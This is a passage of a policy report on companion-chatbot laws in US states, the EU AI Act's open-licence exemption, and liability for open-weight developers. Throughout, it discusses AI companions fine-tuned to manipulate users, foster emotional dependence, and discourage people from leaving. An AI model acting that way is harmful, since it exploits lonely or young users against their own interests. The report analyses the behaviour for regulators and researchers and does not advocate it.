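### Companion chatbot laws in the United States

Twelve US states have passed laws on companion chatbots. Eichen explains in *Chatbot laws coming to a state near you* that these laws bind whoever makes the chatbot available to the public, regardless of the underlying model. An investigator therefore doesn't have to find out which model an app runs.

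New York's law, which took effect on 5 November 2025, requires companion apps to remind all users that they are talking to AI, at the start of a session and every three hours. Apps must also have a protocol for users who mention suicide or self-harm. The law doesn't prohibit apps from pleading with users to stay. Violations can cost up to $15,000 a day, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*.

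California came close to prohibiting this. One draft of its first companion chatbot law, SB 243, would have required reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving unpredictable rewards or "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee. A later version, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed, targeted manipulative strategies for maximising engagement. The law that took effect in January 2026 has no such rule. It requires notices that the chatbot is AI, protocols for suicide and self-harm, and some extra protection for users the company knows are minors.

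In September 2026 California replaced those extra protections with stronger ones. The new law, SB 1119, is called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025. OpenAI supported the bill (Lecher 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). Most of its requirements take effect on 1 July 2027. Companies must assess risks before releasing or substantially modifying a chatbot, publish a safety policy, and turn off push notifications and lasting memory by default (Eichen and Leong 2026, *Adam's Law*). They must also set default limits on chat time and undergo independent audits, which no other state's companion law requires (Tobey, Carr and Atleson 2026, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*). A child who suffers actual harm can sue, or a parent can on the child's behalf.

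These duties could be quite effective against harmful fine-tuning. Retraining an AI companion to hold on to users is arguably a substantial modification, so the company would have to assess the risks to children before releasing it. An auditor might also see internal records that outside researchers can't.

But a company that excludes minors avoids nearly all of this. It only has to check users' ages and publish a description of how it does that. Under the state's proposed rules, neither an "adults only" line in its terms nor users' own statements about their age will be enough. Many apps will be able to use an age signal from the phone's operating system, however, so the check may not cost much.

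Other states follow the same pattern. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, find that duties to prevent manipulation or dependence generally protect only minors, and that New York and Rhode Island have no heightened duties even for them. Colorado's law comes closest to describing harmful fine-tuning. It requires reasonable measures, for minors only, against "optimizing a response that simulates emotional dependence or isolation from real-world supports". Connecticut prohibits offering minors a chatbot if its capability for certain harmful interactions is reasonably foreseeable. A violation of this rule may be easier to prove, because a tester could demonstrate the capability without finding a child who had been hurt.

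The table applies these laws to the small company's app.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | If the app discourages adults from leaving | If it does the same to children |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | In force | Banned if it impairs their decisions and significant harm is likely | The same, plus a ban on exploiting their age |
| New York | In force | No specific ban; AI notices and a crisis protocol | The same as for adults |
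| California | SB 243 in force; most of Adam's Law from July 2027 | No specific ban; AI notices and a crisis protocol | Risk assessment, audits, time limits and protective defaults from July 2027 |
| Colorado | From 2027 | No specific ban; AI notices and a crisis protocol | Reasonable measures against simulated dependence |

### Open licences and the original developer

The companion laws don't apply to the developer of the original model unless it also runs a chatbot. The EU regulates model developers, but it exempts some that publish their weights from writing the technical documentation required for other general-purpose models. Those developers still need a copyright policy and a summary of their training data.

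To qualify, a developer must release the model under a free and open-source licence that lets people use, alter and distribute it. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines rule out licences that allow only non-commercial use or set limits based on the number of users. Llama 4's licence, with its 700-million-user limit, therefore seems to fail. The guidelines allow proportionate safety terms that restrict uses posing a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. A brief clause banning such uses might qualify, but a long list of banned uses, like those in many use policies, is more doubtful.

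The exemption therefore slightly favours developers that drop their use restrictions, because an MIT licence clearly qualifies and a behavioural-use licence may not. It only spares developers some documentation, so it probably had little influence on Google's or Alibaba's choice of licence.

A developer loses the exemption, whatever the model's licence, if the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer then has to assess and reduce those risks. The EU's voluntary code of practice for such developers lists harmful manipulation among them, but describes it as manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions. That description does not cover an AI companion that keeps one lonely person up late at night.

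California considered a broader duty in SB 1047. According to a summary by the California Legislature, developers would have had to address the risk that a model or a "covered model derivative" could cause or materially enable a critical harm. Their duties would therefore have extended to models that others had altered. Critical harms included mass casualties and damage of at least $500 million, far more harm than a companion app is likely to cause.

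Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. Its successor, SB 53, became law a year later after liability provisions were removed, as Winshell (2025) reports in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*. SB 1047 would have required developers to keep the ability to shut their models down, whereas a 2025 version of its successor would have required them only to say whether they had kept it for models under their control, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53*. No developer can shut down a model whose weights are on other people's computers.

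### The dispute over developer liability

Atkinson (2025) argues in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt* that open models should not be exempt from the standards that apply to closed ones. Until January 2025, Atkinson was a lawyer at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that publishes open models. Atkinson accepts that openness helps researchers reproduce results and study how models work, and would keep a narrow safe harbour for genuine non-commercial research, but finds little evidence that open models benefit society more than closed ones. Atkinson also accuses supporters of open models of giving too little weight to deliberate misuse, and of circular reasoning when they answer that more openness will solve the problems openness causes.

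Opponents of liability reply that it would end open release, because a company facing unlimited claims would sensibly stop publishing its weights. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued against SB 1047 in *Fortune* in August 2024, saying that no developer can predict every use of its model and that the bill would punish the original developer for what others did. Rishi Bommasani, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues made the related argument in *Science* that year that the same liability rule burdens an open developer far more than a closed one, because the open developer can't watch users or cut them off.

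The disagreement is partly about what equal treatment means. Much of Atkinson's article concerns developers' own conduct, such as copying protected works or mishandling personal data. Publishing a model's weights doesn't excuse that conduct, and applying ordinary law to it wouldn't make developers liable for what third parties do. Liability for a third party's fine-tuning goes much further and needs its own justification.

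That liability could be strict or based on negligence. Under strict liability, the developer would pay for harm from a derivative model no matter how careful it had been, and Li's prediction would be quite plausible. Under negligence, a court would ask whether the developer took reasonable care before release. OpenAI could point to its worst-case tests of gpt-oss, while a developer that had done no testing would have a weaker defense. A negligence standard would probably change how companies release their most dangerous models without stopping them from releasing the rest.

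Neither negligence nor strict liability suits manipulative AI companions well. No known safeguard stops a model from learning to discourage people from leaving, so a court applying a negligence standard would struggle to name a precaution the developer should have taken, other than keeping the weights private. Strict liability would in effect tax every open-weight chatbot for a harm a company can also produce with a prompt.

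In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued Character.AI and Google after her son's suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product-liability claims continue, including the claim that Google was liable as the maker of a component. The ruling gives limited guidance on open release because the case settled before trial and Google's alleged involvement was much closer than that of a developer whose weights a stranger downloads.

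The EU's new Product Liability Directive will introduce a form of developer liability for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and allows claims for medically recognised psychological harm. It excludes open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so a university that published a model would probably be safe. Courts will have to decide whether a company that sells hosting or fine-tuning is acting commercially when it gives away weights. Anyone who substantially modifies a product becomes responsible as its manufacturer, so liability would probably fall first on the companion company.

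### Enforcement so far

Public authorities have mostly used older laws. Kentucky's attorney general sued Character.AI under data-privacy law and rules against unfair and deceptive practices, a case discussed in Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation*. Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, fined Replika's maker €5 million in 2025 for breaching data-protection law. Neither authority had to prove that anyone had fine-tuned a model to manipulate users.

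More lawsuits are likely. Oregon and Washington will let individuals sue chatbot companies for fixed damages, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026), so some users won't have to wait for an attorney general to act. However, ABA Journal reports that President Trump issued an executive order in December 2025 to curb state regulation of AI, with a task force in the Justice Department. The order doesn't repeal state laws by itself, but lawsuits could delay them.

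The companion laws and the AI Act also apply to foreign firms that serve local users, but a small app company with no local staff or assets can ignore a fine. Regulators may then have to ask app stores or payment firms to cut it off. An anonymous hobbyist who publishes a clingy model without running a service may not count as an operator, and people who download the model for private use certainly don't.

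Officials have better access to evidence than developers do when the law can reach the company involved. Under Colorado's draft rules, the attorney general would consider how a company tested and monitored its chatbot and what it did about problems. In product-liability cases, European courts will be able to order a company to disclose evidence and, if it refuses, presume that its product is defective.

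A company's training records would show its intentions more easily than the effects on its users. A rule about how AI companions behave would avoid this problem. If a law prohibited companions from discouraging adults from leaving after they say goodbye, an inspector could send 200 farewells, as De Freitas and colleagues did, and count the replies that broke the rule. The rule would miss subtler kinds of dependence, and would need an exception for replies to someone in danger. California's abandoned draft on "increased engagement" was broader and vaguer, and would have been harder to apply to a companion that users simply enjoyed talking to.
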